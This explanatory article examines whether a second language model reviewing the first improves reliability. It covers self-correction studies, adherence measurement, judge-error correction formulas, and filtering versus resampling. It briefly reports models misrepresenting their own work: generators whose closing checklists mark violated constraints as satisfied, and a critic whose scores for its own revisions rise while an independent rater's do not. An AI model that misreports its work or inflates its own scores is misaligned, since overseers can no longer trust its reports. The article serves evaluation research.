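# Does a Second Language Model Reviewing the First Make Its Outputs More Reliable?

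## What a reviewer pipeline is and why its value is disputed

In a reviewer pipeline, one language model writes an output and a second call, to the same model or another, judges that output before anyone uses it. Suppose a kitchenware retailer wants a notice for each product it sells. Each notice must have at most 100 words, give the model number exactly as it appears on the manufacturer's data sheet, state the two-year warranty, repeat one safety warning word for word, and claim nothing about the product that the data sheet does not support.

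The retailer's program sends a kettle's data sheet and the requirements to a language model, which returns a notice. The model number, warranty and warning are correct, but the notice is too long at 104 words and describes the lid as dishwasher-safe, a claim that isn't in the data sheet. The program then makes a second call, sending the requirements, the data sheet and the notice with an instruction to decide whether the notice meets every requirement and to list any failures. The program publishes the notice on the website if it passes, and holds it back if the verdict lists the excess words or the lid. But the second call may miss both faults or object to the correct warranty sentence, and whether the retailer gains anything by paying for it depends on how often it makes either mistake.

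### The parts of the pipeline and how to score them

The model that writes the notice is the generator. The model call that judges the notice is the reviewer, which papers also call a critic, judge or verifier. A checker, by contrast, is a deterministic program that decides whether a requirement is met. The retailer's five requirements together form the standard. A checker can handle four of them, since a few lines of code can count words and search for a model number, but the fifth needs a person or a model to read the notice.

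To find out whether the pipeline works, the retailer needs ground truth, meaning verdicts that are treated as correct. These can come from a checker, an answer key or careful human labelling, but never from the reviewer under test, because a reviewer that overlooks unsupported claims would overlook them again when scoring itself. The adherence rate is the share of outputs that meet every requirement according to ground truth. If 150 of 200 notices do so, adherence is 75%. Counting individual requirements gives a higher figure for the same notices. If the 50 bad notices contain 60 failures between them, 940 of 1,000 requirements are met, and requirement-level adherence is 94%.

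The term "false positive" can refer to either of two opposite reviewer mistakes. *Using AI You Don't Trust* (2026), a survey of just over 100 business users by the analytics software vendor Databox, asked respondents to look for errors in an AI-written business summary. Of these respondents, 14% marked a correct revenue average as wrong, which Databox calls a false positive because "positive" means that the judge reported an error. In other work, "positive" means that the judge accepted the output, so a false positive is a bad output that got through. A reviewer with a false positive rate of 20% could therefore be too strict or too lax, depending on which definition is used.

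Three plainer terms avoid the problem. The true accept rate is the share of good outputs that the reviewer passes, and the false accept rate is the share of bad outputs that it passes. The false alarm rate is the share of good outputs, or of satisfied requirements, that it flags. If the retailer's reviewer passes 135 of the 150 good notices and 20 of the 50 bad ones, its true accept rate is 90%, its false accept rate is 40% and its false alarm rate is 10%.

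### Three uses of a verdict

What the program does after a rejection matters as much as the verdict. Under filtering, it withholds the rejected output, so the kettle has no notice until a person writes one. Under resampling, it discards the notice and has the generator write a new one from scratch, repeating this until the reviewer accepts an attempt or the budget runs out. In a repair loop, it sends the draft and the reviewer's critique back to the generator for one or more rounds of revision.

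A false accept does the same harm in all three cases, because the bad notice reaches the website. The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after the rejection. In filtering, the retailer loses a usable notice, and in resampling, the generator has to produce another one. A repair loop can make the notice worse, since the generator may rewrite a correct sentence to satisfy a mistaken objection.

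Most of the early research is about repairing a model's responses. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines self-correction as using a model to refine a model's response at the time of use, typically in three stages (first response, feedback, refinement). This definition excludes methods that only choose among several finished answers. A negative result about self-correction therefore doesn't necessarily apply to filtering, in which the reviewer accepts or rejects a response and the text isn't changed afterward.

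### Why a second look might help, and why it might not

The argument for review begins with the hypothesis that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. Kamoi and colleagues trace much of the interest in self-correction to this hypothesis. The kettle notice shows why it is plausible. A generator has to keep track of the length, the warning and the facts while choosing each word, and it commits to early sentences before writing the later ones. A reviewer can read the whole text and check the requirements one at a time.

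If the program passes only the finished notice to a fresh call, the reviewer's input also leaves out the reasoning that led the generator to mention the dishwasher, so that reasoning can't lead the reviewer to the same conclusion.

However, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) begin *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* with a question: if a model can correct its answer, why does it not give the correct answer in the first place? If a model has learned something false, a second call to it relies on the same falsehood, and a different model trained on similar text may well share it. The second call also adds no new information if it sees only what the generator saw. Huang and colleagues also explain how review could make answers worse. With a well-trained model and a careful prompt, the first answer should already be about the best the model can give to that prompt. A request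 for feedback adds to the prompt, and this addition may pull the next answer away from the best one without helping to solve the problem.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different kinds of error. The 104 words are a slip that the generator had enough information to notice, so a second pass can catch it without learning anything new. If the generator had written its notice without the data sheet, relying on a general impression that kettle lids go in the dishwasher, a reviewer with the same impression would not object to the sentence. Only the data sheet could show whether the claim was true. The value of review therefore depends on which kind of error is more common in the task and on whether the reviewer can tell real errors from imagined ones. In the early experiments, the second condition was harder to meet.

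### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan and colleagues prompted a single model to write an answer, comment on it and use the comment to rewrite it, repeatedly and without outside tools. They reported gains with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks that included mathematics, coding and dialogue. One task, CommonGen-Hard, was similar to the retailer's notice because the model had to write a text containing every concept in a given list. The score on that task rose from 44.0 to 67.0.

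Huang and colleagues tested whether such gains also appear in reasoning tasks. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, then answered again with the review in view. The tests included GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In one condition, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

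| Model and test | First answer | Correction with answer key | No answer key, one round | No answer key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Scores in the answer-key column cannot fall below those of the first answers, because only wrong answers are revised. The column shows what revision could achieve with a perfect reviewer. Earlier papers by Kim and colleagues and by Shinn and colleagues used answer keys, and Huang and colleagues found that the improvement disappeared without them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one than fixed a mistake.

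The size of GPT-4's drop is uncertain because each of its scores comes from only 200 questions, so the fall from 95.5 to 89.0 amounts to 13 questions. But scores also fell for GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama-2, and Llama-2 went from 62.0 to 36.5 on GSM8K after two rounds. How much these two models lost varied across three wordings of the review prompt. In one case GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point on GSM8K, but no wording raised either model's score on that benchmark.

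Another experiment in the same paper shows why a pipeline should be compared with a method that uses the same number of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised each other's answers over two rounds, producing nine responses in total, scored 83.0% on GSM8K. A single answer scored 76.7%, but a simple majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

The other experiment used CommonGen-Hard again. Huang and colleagues suspected that the instructions for the first draft had been worse than those for the correction, so the correction step only gave the model information that belonged in the first prompt. In their own run with the original prompts, correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they wrote a better first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 with one call, and adding the original correction step lowered the score to 75.1 and brought the total to seven calls.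 The lesson for the retailer is to put all five requirements into the generator's prompt before crediting the reviewer with any improvement.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) instead tried to supply the missing information by letting the model consult a tool before writing its critique. The tool was a Google search for factual questions, or a code interpreter for mathematical problems that the model solved by writing a program. The model then revised its answer, and the cycle could repeat. On three question-answering sets, with 500 questions from each, search-based critiques raised ChatGPT's average F1 score (a measure of overlap between the given and expected answers) by 7.7 points over its own step-by-step answers. Without the search tool, the model had to supply the evidence from memory, and the average gain shrank to 2.3 points. For text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, the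 average gain without search was practically zero.

The evidence that tools help is mixed. On GSM8K, ChatGPT rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it, so most of that gain did not come from the tool. On another set of arithmetic problems, text-davinci-003 fell from 84.0% to 80.7% with or without the interpreter. On problems about tables, the same model gained 20 points with no tool at all, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models generally can't correct themselves. A weak first prompt, as in CommonGen-Hard, might explain this gain.

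Some of the apparent benefit of reviewing with a search tool comes from the search itself, which the generator could have used from the start. Gou and colleagues tested a version of ChatGPT that could search while composing its first answer. Search-based review then barely changed the score on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts (50.2 before, 50.0 after). It still added more than seven points on AmbigNQ, a set of ambiguous questions.

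Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work up to May 2024 and attributed much of the contradiction to how researchers had set up their comparisons. In their view, a fair test starts from the best possible first response, one that already draws on whatever information the correction step can use, and never uses an answer key that a real deployment would lack. Showing that correction improves that first response does not show that the final result is better than other uses of the same effort would produce, and many studies had not compared against strong enough alternatives to establish that.

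By this measure, no study up to then had shown a prompted model reliably correcting itself in general tasks. Kamoi and colleagues did find that correction worked where reliable external feedback was available, e.g. from running code, and where developers had trained models for correction on large amounts of data. It also worked in a few unusually favourable tasks, such as those whose answers break down into parts that a model can verify separately. They concluded that the bottleneck was producing the feedback.

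The retailer's standard arguably has some of these favourable properties. It has five parts. Checkers can give reliable feedback on four of them, and the data sheet provides evidence on the fifth. Notices also differ from the mathematics problems in GSM8K, so poor results on GSM8K don't by themselves show that review would work poorly on notices.

These experiments are further limited because they used models from 2023 and earlier, far weaker than those companies deploy in late 2026, and mostly had one model correct itself. Kamoi and colleagues set aside correction by a different model when they asked whether models can improve their own answers. They noted that existing work on such correction mostly had small, specially trained models correct large ones, or had models of similar ability debate. The early dispute therefore left largely open what happens when a capable model reviews another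 model's work.

### A common practice in 2026

UK business leaders are already using one AI to fact-check another, according to research by the company GWI reported in the trade publication ITPro (Woollacott, 2026, *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*). Among these leaders, 81% used AI as an everyday tool, and 56% had relied on an AI's output for a major decision and found out afterward that the output was wrong or misleading.

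Databox, which has a product to sell, surveyed a much smaller sample and found that 37% of respondents had put the same question to a different AI within the past 30 days. This was the most common way of verifying an answer. Only 23% had recalculated the numbers from the source data. Asking a second model the same question produces a second answer rather than a review, because the second model need not see the first answer. The person acts as the reviewer by comparing the two. In the test with the flawed summary, respondents who habitually went back to the source data caught nearly three times as many real errors as those who relied on a second AI. However, this tested people rather than pipelines, and the respondents who checked the source data may have been more careful in general.

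## Measuring how many outputs truly meet the standard

If the retailer's reviewer passes 88% of notices, the retailer still doesn't know how many notices are good. The 88% includes bad notices the reviewer missed and leaves out good ones it wrongly rejected. To find the adherence rate, the retailer should first write each requirement as a yes-or-no test and decide where ground truth will come from. It can then measure the generator alone, run every version of the pipeline on the same data sheets, and count how many notices each version fixed and how many it broke.

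### Turning the standard into yes-or-no tests

"At most 100 words" is a yes-or-no test once someone decides whether "dishwasher-safe" counts as one word or two and whether the title counts. The requirement about unsupported claims takes more work to turn into such a test. A person could list every factual statement in the notice and check whether the data sheet contains or directly implies it. They would follow written rulings on borderline cases, such as whether the notice may call the kettle large if the sheet gives a capacity of 1.7 litres. The notice meets the requirement only if every statement passes.

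Specific questions can also make judges more consistent. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, had two of Anthropic's Claude models assess 259 answers from a business-analysis agent, once with a yes-or-no checklist and once with an overall score from 1 to 5. Differences between the answers, rather than disagreement between the two models, accounted for 86% of the variation in checklist scores and 81% in overall scores.

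The gap was wider for labels describing how a conversation had gone for the user. When the models chose the label directly, their kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.63. When they only filled in a checklist of specific events, such as the user repeating a request, and fixed rules turned those events into a label, kappa was 0.81. Some of the checklist's advantage may come from Ren and Ahn leaving out items on which the two models disagreed too often. Two models from the same company can also agree on a wrong label.

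An overall score can obscure a clear violation of one constraint. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had models write research proposals under five to eight hard constraints, then pressed them over several turns to make the proposals more novel and harder to criticise. One brief excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents, but the proposal put the limit at 1,000. Claude Opus 4.6 treated the limit as ambiguously handled when asked for a single adherence score, but marked it as violated when asked about each constraint separately.

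A report should give both requirement-level and whole-output adherence, because the gap between them can be large. If a generator meets each of five requirements 95% of the time, and failures on different requirements are independent, about 77% of its notices (0.95⁵) will meet all five, and almost one in four will have at least one fault.

Failures are often not independent, so the share of outputs that meet every requirement has to be counted directly, not calculated from the failure rates for individual requirements. In Kruthof's study, people labelled 41 proposals that models had written under pressure, each with about six constraints, and found that 14.7% of the constraints were violated. If the violations had been independent, about 61% of the proposals would have contained at least one. Only 37% did, because the violations were concentrated in the same proposals. The rates for individual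 requirements are still useful for finding which requirement causes the failures.

### Choosing the ground truth

A program check takes little compute, but it tests only what its code looks for. A search for the kettle's model number will succeed even if the notice gives that number to a spare filter. Kruthof could write checkers for only 104 of 234 constraints, and 14 of those checkers covered only one clause of the constraint. The checkers also had to ignore sentences that repeated a limit, because a proposal can state its budget cap and still exceed it.

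Those checkers agreed with a model judge in 96.3% of 2,981 comparisons, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.16. The checkers flagged 0.5% of the items and the judge flagged 3.9%, so most of the agreement came from both passing items that had nothing wrong with them. When failures are this rare, raw agreement is weak evidence that a judge can find them.

Answer keys suit tasks with one correct answer, such as the GSM8K mathematics problems. A key can contain mistakes, and it usually covers only the final answer, so a model that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still gets full credit. A program that compares outputs with the key may also reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. The retailer cannot use a key to judge a notice as a whole, because many different notices would meet the standard.

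An experimenter can plant errors by taking a good notice and damaging it in a known way, for example, by changing the warranty from two years to three. This gives the retailer as many bad notices as it wants. Without planted errors, 300 notices at 90% adherence contain only about 30 bad ones, and a false accept rate of 50% measured on 30 notices has a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

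Ren and Ahn used the method to test an alarm meant to catch a bad new version of their agent. They blanked answers in the logs, inserted unwanted sentences and made users appear to repeat requests. The alarm caught a rise of 3.2 percentage points in failed answers in 80% of trials, but repeated requests had to rise by 18.1 points for the alarm to catch them as often. But planted errors can't be used to measure how often the generator makes each mistake, and a reviewer may find a simple planted substitution easier to spot than a plausible claim the generator invented. Experiments that use planted errors to choose between reviewers have the same weakness.

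Human labels come closest to measuring what the retailer cares about, and checking the requirement about unsupported claims probably requires them. But they are slow to collect, and raters disagree. Four volunteers, including Kruthof, labelled proposals without knowing which model had written them or under what conditions. On one set of 55 proposals, one rater flagged 31 violations and another flagged 86. Kruthof collected three labels for each constraint and took the middle one, which limits the influence of an unusually strict or lenient rater.

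Whoever provides the labels has to read the whole output. Ren and Ahn first gave their model judges only the beginning and end of long reports, about 6% of the text, and about 90% of the reports passed a test for internal contradictions. When the judges had the full text, only one report in 20 passed. A person who reads only the opening and closing paragraphs would make the same mistake.

For the notices, the retailer could use programs to check the first four requirements and have two people check the fifth, with a third settling disagreements. None of the three people should know which version of the pipeline produced a notice.

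### Comparing versions of the pipeline

The retailer should first measure the generator alone, with all five requirements already in its prompt, as the CommonGen-Hard results suggest. It should save these drafts as the starting point for every version that reviews or revises. Otherwise one version may look better only because it started from better drafts.

Each version in such a comparison is called an arm. A repair loop needs four others beside it.

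| Arm | What the program does | What the retailer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Releases the first draft | The generator's own adherence rate |
| Revise-only | Asks for a revision without giving a critique | How much a second attempt achieves without a critique |
| Resampling at equal cost | Replaces rejected drafts with fresh ones, within the repair loop's budget | Whether revising works better than starting again |
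| Perfect feedback | Sends back the true list of failures, taken from ground truth | How much a better reviewer could achieve |

Giving the revise-only arm the same rejected drafts that the repair loop revises isolates the effect of the critique. If the arm revises every draft instead, it risks making more good notices worse, and the comparison mixes the effect of the critique with the effect of choosing which drafts to revise. A second run that revises every draft shows whether the retailer needed the reviewer at all.

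A comparison at equal cost should match the money spent, since a review call that includes a long data sheet can cost more than generating the notice. The retailer can also test a cheaper alternative with no reviewer, in which the program generates several drafts and releases the first that passes the four automatic checks. The majority vote that beat mutual criticism on GSM8K also used no reviewer.

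The perfect-feedback arm helps show whether the reviewer or the generator is limiting repairs. Suppose 50 of 200 drafts are bad. If the generator repairs 45 of them when given a true list of failures, but only 15 when given the reviewer's critique, the reviewer is the limit. If it repairs only 15 even with the true list, a better reviewer would not help much. Like the answer-key runs on GSM8K, this arm is for measurement only.

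### Fixed, broken and uncertain

Suppose 150 of the 200 first drafts are good and a repair loop raises the number to 160. The loop may have fixed 10 bad notices and left the rest alone, or it may have fixed 30 and broken 20 good ones. The adherence rate is 80% in both cases, but the second loop does a lot of damage, and a small change in the mix of products could eliminate its gain.

The two cases also differ in the strength of their evidence. A paired test uses only the notices whose status changed and calculates how often a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur if fixing and breaking were equally likely. For ten fixed and none broken, that is about once in 500 experiments. For 30 fixed and 20 broken, it is about once in five, so the retailer couldn't rule out luck.

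*VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used such a test to check whether written lessons drawn from past misses helped a system find more physical and other faults in AI-generated video. The system found 340 of 502 known faults without the lessons and 375 with them. With the lessons, it found 62 faults that it had missed without them, but missed 27 that it had found. A split that uneven would arise by chance about three times in 10,000.

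An adherence rate measured on a sample has a margin of error. For a rate *a* measured on *n* independent outputs, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). At 90% adherence, 300 outputs give a margin of about plus or minus 3.4 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 86.6% to 93.4%. Halving the margin takes 1,200 outputs. When the retailer compares arms, using the same data sheets in both makes the comparison more precise, because both arms then include the same easy and difficult sheets.

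The formula assumes that outputs are independent. This assumption fails if several notices come from one data sheet or if many products share a manufacturer's template. Ren and Ahn showed how misleading the results can then be by repeatedly splitting their agent's users into two random halves, so that no real difference existed, and comparing the halves on seven measures. A test that treated every exchange as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of splits, compared with the roughly 28% expected from seven independent measures. A few heavy users had contributed many similar exchanges, so whichever half they landed in looked different. When Ren and Ahn treated users as the unit and adjusted the thresholds, the share of splits with a false alarm fell to 4.5%.

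The retailer should likewise group notices by data sheet, or by template if the template causes shared errors. It should also set aside some data sheets for the final measurement, because choosing the best prompt or number of rounds using those same sheets inflates the winning score.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

People can't label every notice in a large batch, but a model judge can assess all of them. If the retailer knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can work back from the pass rate to the adherence rate. Two groups of outputs pass: the good ones that the judge accepts correctly and the bad ones that it accepts by mistake. In symbols, with *P* for the pass rate, *a* for adherence, *T* for the true accept rate and *F* for the false accept rate:

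*P* = *aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*

Solving for *a* gives the correction:

*a* = (*P* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

If the reviewer passes 88% of all notices, 95% of good ones and 50% of bad ones, the share that meet the standard is (0.88 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or 84.4%. Of 1,000 notices, about 844 are then good and 802 of those pass. The other 156 are bad and 78 of those pass, for a total of 880 passes, which matches the 88% pass rate.

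With these error rates, the pass rate is too high when true adherence is below about 91%, because missed faults outnumber false alarms. Above that point, so few notices are bad that false alarms outnumber missed faults, and the pass rate is too low.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language-model judges and showed how to calculate the uncertainty of the corrected estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contains the same derivation, which requires *T* and *F* to differ. If a judge passes good and bad outputs equally often, its pass rate carries no information about adherence.

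The corrected figure is uncertain because all three of its inputs are estimates. With *n* outputs in the main batch, and a labelled sample of *g* good and *b* bad outputs for measuring the judge, the approximate variance is:

[*P*(1 − *P*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)²*F*(1 − *F*)/*b* + *a*²*T*(1 − *T*)/*g*] / (*T* − *F*)²

The final division reduces the estimate's precision the most. In the worked example *T* − *F* is 0.45, so dividing by it more than doubles any error in the numerator. With 1,000 notices in the batch and a labelled sample of 100 good and 100 bad ones, the 95% margin is about plus or minus 9.8 points, so the retailer can say only that adherence is between about 75% and 94%. Lee and colleagues recommend splitting the labels unevenly, according to which error rate adds more uncertainty. Here that means labelling about 140 good notices and 60 bad ones, which narrows the margin to about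 9.2 points.

Labelling 200 randomly chosen notices without using the judge would give a margin of about 5 points. The more elaborate method does worse because this judge is too weak. Lee and colleagues worked out when using a corrected judge is better than labelling alone, assuming that the judge can assess an unlimited number of outputs. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs needs about 85% accuracy when adherence is 50%, and about 93% when adherence is 90%. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

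The intervals at least appear reliable. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often people preferred each of six models on Chatbot Arena, and repeated this over 100 random divisions of the data. Their 95% intervals contained the true figure between 95% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which would be too wide to detect most improvements a reviewer might bring.

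A bootstrap can also handle grouped data. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of Nature-family papers, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. On a labelled sample, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of the 94 others as similar. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, drew new values for the two error rates to reflect the small labelled sample, and applied the correction. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the range. Drawing whole papers kept pairs from the same paper together, and the retailer could likewise draw whole data sheets.

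### How far a judge can be from human labels

Even a modern model judge can have a false accept rate above 50%. In Kruthof's comparison, human raters and a model judge both assessed 486 constraint items from 78 proposals. The human raters marked 61 items as unmet, and the judge passed 48 of those, a false accept rate of 79%. The judge flagged only 26 items, 13 of which the human raters considered satisfied. It therefore overestimated how many items were satisfied, passing 94.7% of them when the human raters passed 87.4%.

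"Unmet" here covers constraints that a proposal stretched as well as those it clearly violated, and reasonable people disagree about stretching. But people called 27 of the 486 items clear violations, while the judge called none of them that. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the judge could read the generator's closing checklist, which often marked every constraint as satisfied, while Kruthof had removed it from what people saw. Some of the judge's leniency may have come from accepting the checklist without verifying it.

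The choice of judge also changed the results. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that 7.9% of the proposals GPT-5.4 wrote under pressure fell short of full adherence, while GPT-5.4 judged that 42.1% did. The two judges agreed much better about how far pressure lowered each model's average score, so a comparison between arms may be reliable even when the absolute rate is not. The size of the difference can still be wrong. On 67 proposals that people also scored, the drop was 0.42 points on a four-point scale when the model judged and 1.11 points when people did.

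### Measuring again after a repair loop

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the main batch as in the labelled sample. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the proportion of good outputs changes, provided that the judge's error rates on good outputs and on bad outputs stay the same. A repair loop breaks this condition if the retailer uses its reviewer as the judge, because the loop removes the faults that the reviewer can detect.

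Suppose that 800 of 1,000 first drafts are good and 200 are bad, and the reviewer again accepts 95% of good drafts and 50% of bad ones. It catches 100 of the bad drafts, and the generator fixes them all. If the reviewer judges the 100 bad drafts it missed the same way again, its false accept rate rises to 100%. If the good drafts it wrongly flagged also pass after rewording, the pass rate is 100%, while true adherence is 90%. Correcting that pass rate with the original error rates gives an estimated adherence rate of 111%.

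The retailer can tell that an impossible answer is wrong, but a less successful loop can produce a wrong answer that looks plausible. Suppose the generator fixes only 80 of the 100 caught drafts and the reviewer still objects to 40 good notices. The pass rate is then 94%, which the old error rates convert to 98%, although true adherence is 88%. Real reviewers vary from one call to the next and would catch some of the earlier misses on a second look, so the distortion is largest when the reviewer's misses are systematic.

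The same problem arises when the retailer uses one set of error rates to compare two generators. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions with an answer key, using Mistral Large as the judge. By the answer key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

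The judge was far better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma, with a gap between its true and false accept rates of 38 points for Qwen and only 9 for Gemma. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts from the adherence rate in a labelled sample of each model's own outputs and uses the judge's verdicts on the larger batch only to adjust it. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate depends mostly on the labels. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

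First drafts and repaired drafts can differ just as two models' outputs can, so the retailer needs new labels for a random sample of final notices. The sample has to include notices that the reviewer accepted at the first attempt, because these include the faulty ones it missed. Fiedler also recommends publishing the judge's error rates and their intervals alongside any corrected figure, and making a weaker claim when those rates are poor or differ between the systems being compared.

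VeriPhy shows that a reviewer's scores for its own revisions can rise while a separate rater's scores barely change. Xu and colleagues had their system review videos from the generator Cosmos3-Nano, rewrite the prompt when it found a fault, and generate the video again. The system acted on 87 of 589 clips. Its own plausibility score rose for 63 of the 87, and it rated 49 of the 65 clips it had first rated implausible as plausible after revision. The researchers then scored the same clips with an automatic rater that was not part of the loop. The share of clips rated good at both following the prompt and obeying everyday physics went from 22.8% to 23.1%, and the average physics score went from 3.59 to 3.58 out of 5.

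Xu and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the videos improved in ways the second rater could not detect, or whether only the critic's score improved. The small number of revised clips doesn't explain the flat result by itself. If the second rater had also judged that all 49 reversals turned a bad clip into a good one, its share of good clips would have risen by about eight points. Some of the 87 clips were presumably flagged because the critic had judged them too harshly, so its scores for those would tend to rise on a second judgment even if the new prompt had changed nothing that mattered. The experiment didn't regenerate the flagged clips without the critique, which would have shown how much of the gain came from this effect. Having people compare the 87 pairs of clips without knowing which was the revision could show whether the rest of the gain was real.

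## Accepting, rejecting or resampling on the reviewer's verdict

Once the retailer knows the generator's adherence rate and the reviewer's error rates, it can calculate the effect of filtering before paying for a full run. To predict the effect of resampling, it also needs to know whether the generator fails occasionally on every product or repeatedly on the same few.

### What filtering gains and what it costs

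The share of notices that pass is, as before, *aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*, where *a* is the generator's adherence rate and *T* and *F* are the reviewer's true and false accept rates. Only the first term counts good notices, so the adherence rate among accepted notices is:

*aT* / (*aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*)

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, gave the name verifier gain to the difference between this figure and *a*. It simplifies to:

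*a*(1 − *a*)(*T* − *F*) / (*aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*)

The gain is positive whenever the reviewer passes good notices more often than bad ones. It shrinks toward zero as *a* approaches 100%, because few bad notices remain to catch. The table shows the effect of a reviewer that passes 95% of good notices and 30% of bad ones.

| Share of all notices, unless stated | Generator at 80% adherence | Generator at 95% adherence |
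|---|---|---|
| Released | 82.0% | 91.8% |
| Good but withheld | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Bad and withheld | 14.0% | 3.5% |
| Adherence among released notices | 92.7% | 98.4% |
| Verifier gain | 12.7 points | 3.4 points |

With the weaker generator, the retailer withholds 3.5 bad notices from its website for every good one. With the stronger generator, most of the notices it withholds are good. Filtering still cuts the share of bad notices among those released by roughly two-thirds in both cases, from 20% to 7.3% with the weaker generator and from 5% to 1.6% with the stronger one. If one false safety claim could injure a customer, the 3.4-point reduction with the stronger generator may be worth the loss of good notices.

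Lowering the false accept rate usually helps more than raising the true accept rate. With the 80% generator, a reviewer that passed every good notice would raise adherence among released notices only from 92.7% to 93.0%. Halving the false accept rate to 15% would raise it to 96.2%.

Real reviewers differ widely in how they trade wrong acceptances against wrong rejections. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors in model training, cites a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of bad answers and rejected 16.2% of good ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It also cites AceMath-7B-RM, a small model trained to score mathematical answers, which accepted 2.0% of bad answers and rejected 39.2% of good ones. With a generator at 80% adherence, the first reviewer would release 74% of outputs, of which 91% would be good, and the second would release 49%, of which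 99% would be good. The 2.0% figure was measured on planted errors, so the rate may be higher for natural mistakes.

A very lenient reviewer adds little. The model judge in Kruthof's study had a false accept rate of 79%, and filtering on its verdicts would have raised requirement-level adherence by only about two points.

### Why resampling can undo the gain

Filtering leaves 18% of the products in the first example without a notice. Resampling seems to solve this. Lu and colleagues state that with unlimited resampling, the share of correct outputs converges to the reviewer's precision, which is the adherence rate among accepted outputs. The retailer would then have a notice for every product, with 92.7% adherence.

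The result depends on how the failures are distributed. Suppose the generator always succeeds on 80% of data sheets and always fails on the other 20%, perhaps because those sheets describe two kettles in one table and the generator mixes them up. If each bad draft has a 30% chance of passing review, the reviewer will have accepted a bad notice for about 66% of these harder sheets after three attempts, and 97% after ten. With no limit on attempts, it eventually accepts a bad notice for every one of them, and adherence ends at 80%, the same as without a reviewer.

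From the second attempt on, the program releases more bad notices than good ones. Per 1,000 products, the first attempt releases 760 good notices and 60 bad ones, the second adds 38 good and 42 bad, and the third adds 2 good and 29 bad. By the third attempt, nearly all the easy sheets have left the queue, so the program is mostly giving bad notices another chance to pass.

Lu and colleagues' claim holds if every prompt is equally difficult. If the generator has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every data sheet, an accepted notice has a 92.7% chance of being good, however many rejections came before it. Between these extremes, the result depends on the mix of easy and hard prompts. In each row below, average adherence is 80% and filtering raises it to 92.7%.

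| Chance of a good notice on each attempt | Adherence after unlimited resampling |
|---|---|
| 80% on every sheet | 92.7% |
| 95% on half the sheets, 65% on the rest | 91.9% |
| 95% on four-fifths of the sheets, 20% on the rest | 87.5% |
| 100% on four-fifths of the sheets, 0% on the rest | 80.0% |

Under filtering, hard sheets contribute few notices to the released set because the reviewer rejects most of their notices. Under unlimited resampling, every sheet contributes exactly one notice. If the reviewer's error rates are the same for every sheet, differences in difficulty can therefore make the share of correct notices under resampling lower than the reviewer's precision, but never higher. The drop is small when difficulty varies moderately, but large when a group of sheets almost never yields a correct notice.

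Lu and colleagues tested their prediction on 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem and using the last attempt if the verifier accepted none. Pairs with a higher predicted gain tended to improve more, and this correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three. The measure is therefore useful for ranking reviewers. But a correlation doesn't show that adherence reaches the predicted level, and ten attempts fall short of the unlimited case.

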